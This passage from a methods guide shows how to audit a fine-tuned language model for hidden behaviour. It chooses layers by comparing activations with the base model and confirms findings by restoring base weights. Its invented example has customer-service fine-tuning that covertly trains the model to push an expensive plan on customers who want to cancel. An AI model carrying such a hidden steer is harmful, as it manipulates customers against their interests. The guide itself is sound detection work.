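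2. **Compare with seed variation.** Repeat the fine-tuning with another random seed and measure the distance between the two fine-tuned models at each layer. An outside auditor without the training data could fine-tune the base model twice on similar public data, which gives a rougher estimate.
3. **Separate local from inherited change.** Feed each fine-tuned layer the input that the base model's layer received, and measure how much its output differs from the base layer's.
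4. **Choose the layers.** Take one from the middle of the network and one from the last third, preferring layers with high local change and more change than a new seed produces. Add any early layer that stands out from its neighbours.
5. **Read the differences.** Apply the Activation Difference Lens or a BatchTopK crosscoder at the chosen layers, form a hypothesis about the new behaviour, and test it by prompting both models.
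6. **Confirm by intervention.** Put the base model's weights back into a few layers at a time and see whether the behaviour disappears. Do the same with layers that did not stand out, as a control.

### An invented example

Suppose a company fine-tunes a 32-layer chat model on customer-service conversations. Some of these conversations teach the model to promote an expensive plan whenever a customer asks to cancel, but an auditor inspecting the model does not know this. The numbers in this example are invented. The table shows eight of the layers, with activations taken before the final normalisation.

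| Layer | Procrustes, customer service | Procrustes, unrelated text | Mean shift, customer service | Mean shift, unrelated text | Procrustes between two seeds | Local change in layer's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 2% |
| 7 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 18% |
| 12 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 4% |
| 17 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 15% |
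| 22 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 5% |
| 27 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 13% |
| 30 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 6% |
| 32 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 4% |

Layer 32 is a poor choice for inspection, even though it changed most. It changed almost as much on unrelated text, and the change was only 1.5 times the difference between runs with two different seeds. Its own new weights altered its output by just 4%, so most of the change came from earlier layers. An auditor who inspected only this layer might notice little more than a new tone.

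The auditor instead chooses layers 17 and 27, which have the highest local change in the middle and last thirds of the model. Layer 17 also has a clear mean shift on unrelated text, which the Activation Difference Lens may be able to read. Layer 7 is an early outlier. Its Procrustes distance on customer-service text is only 0.09, but that is nine times the difference between seeds, and the layer barely changed on unrelated text.

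At layer 17, the activation difference translates into words such as "premium" and "upgrade". The auditor writes 200 test conversations in which a customer asks to cancel. The fine-tuned model promotes the expensive plan in 62% of them and the base model in 3%. The auditor then restores the base weights a few layers at a time.

| Layers with base weights restored | Conversations promoting the plan |
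|---|---|
| None | 62% |
| 6–8 | 24% |
| 10–12 (control) | 61% |
| 16–18 | 19% |
| 26–28 | 47% |
| 31–32 | 60% |

The behaviour depends mostly on the layers around 7 and 17, and very little on the two layers nearest the output. To check whether the late layers could produce it alone, the auditor runs the four-cell test and also lets the combined model write whole answers. The combined model, with base layers up to 19 and fine-tuned layers above them, promotes the plan in only 9% of conversations, so the late layers depend on the earlier changes.

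Restoring layers 31 and 32 could have reduced the figure from 62% to 10% with the same profile. In that case, the auditor should have added layer 32 to the inspection, even though its change looked mostly inherited and varied so much between seeds.
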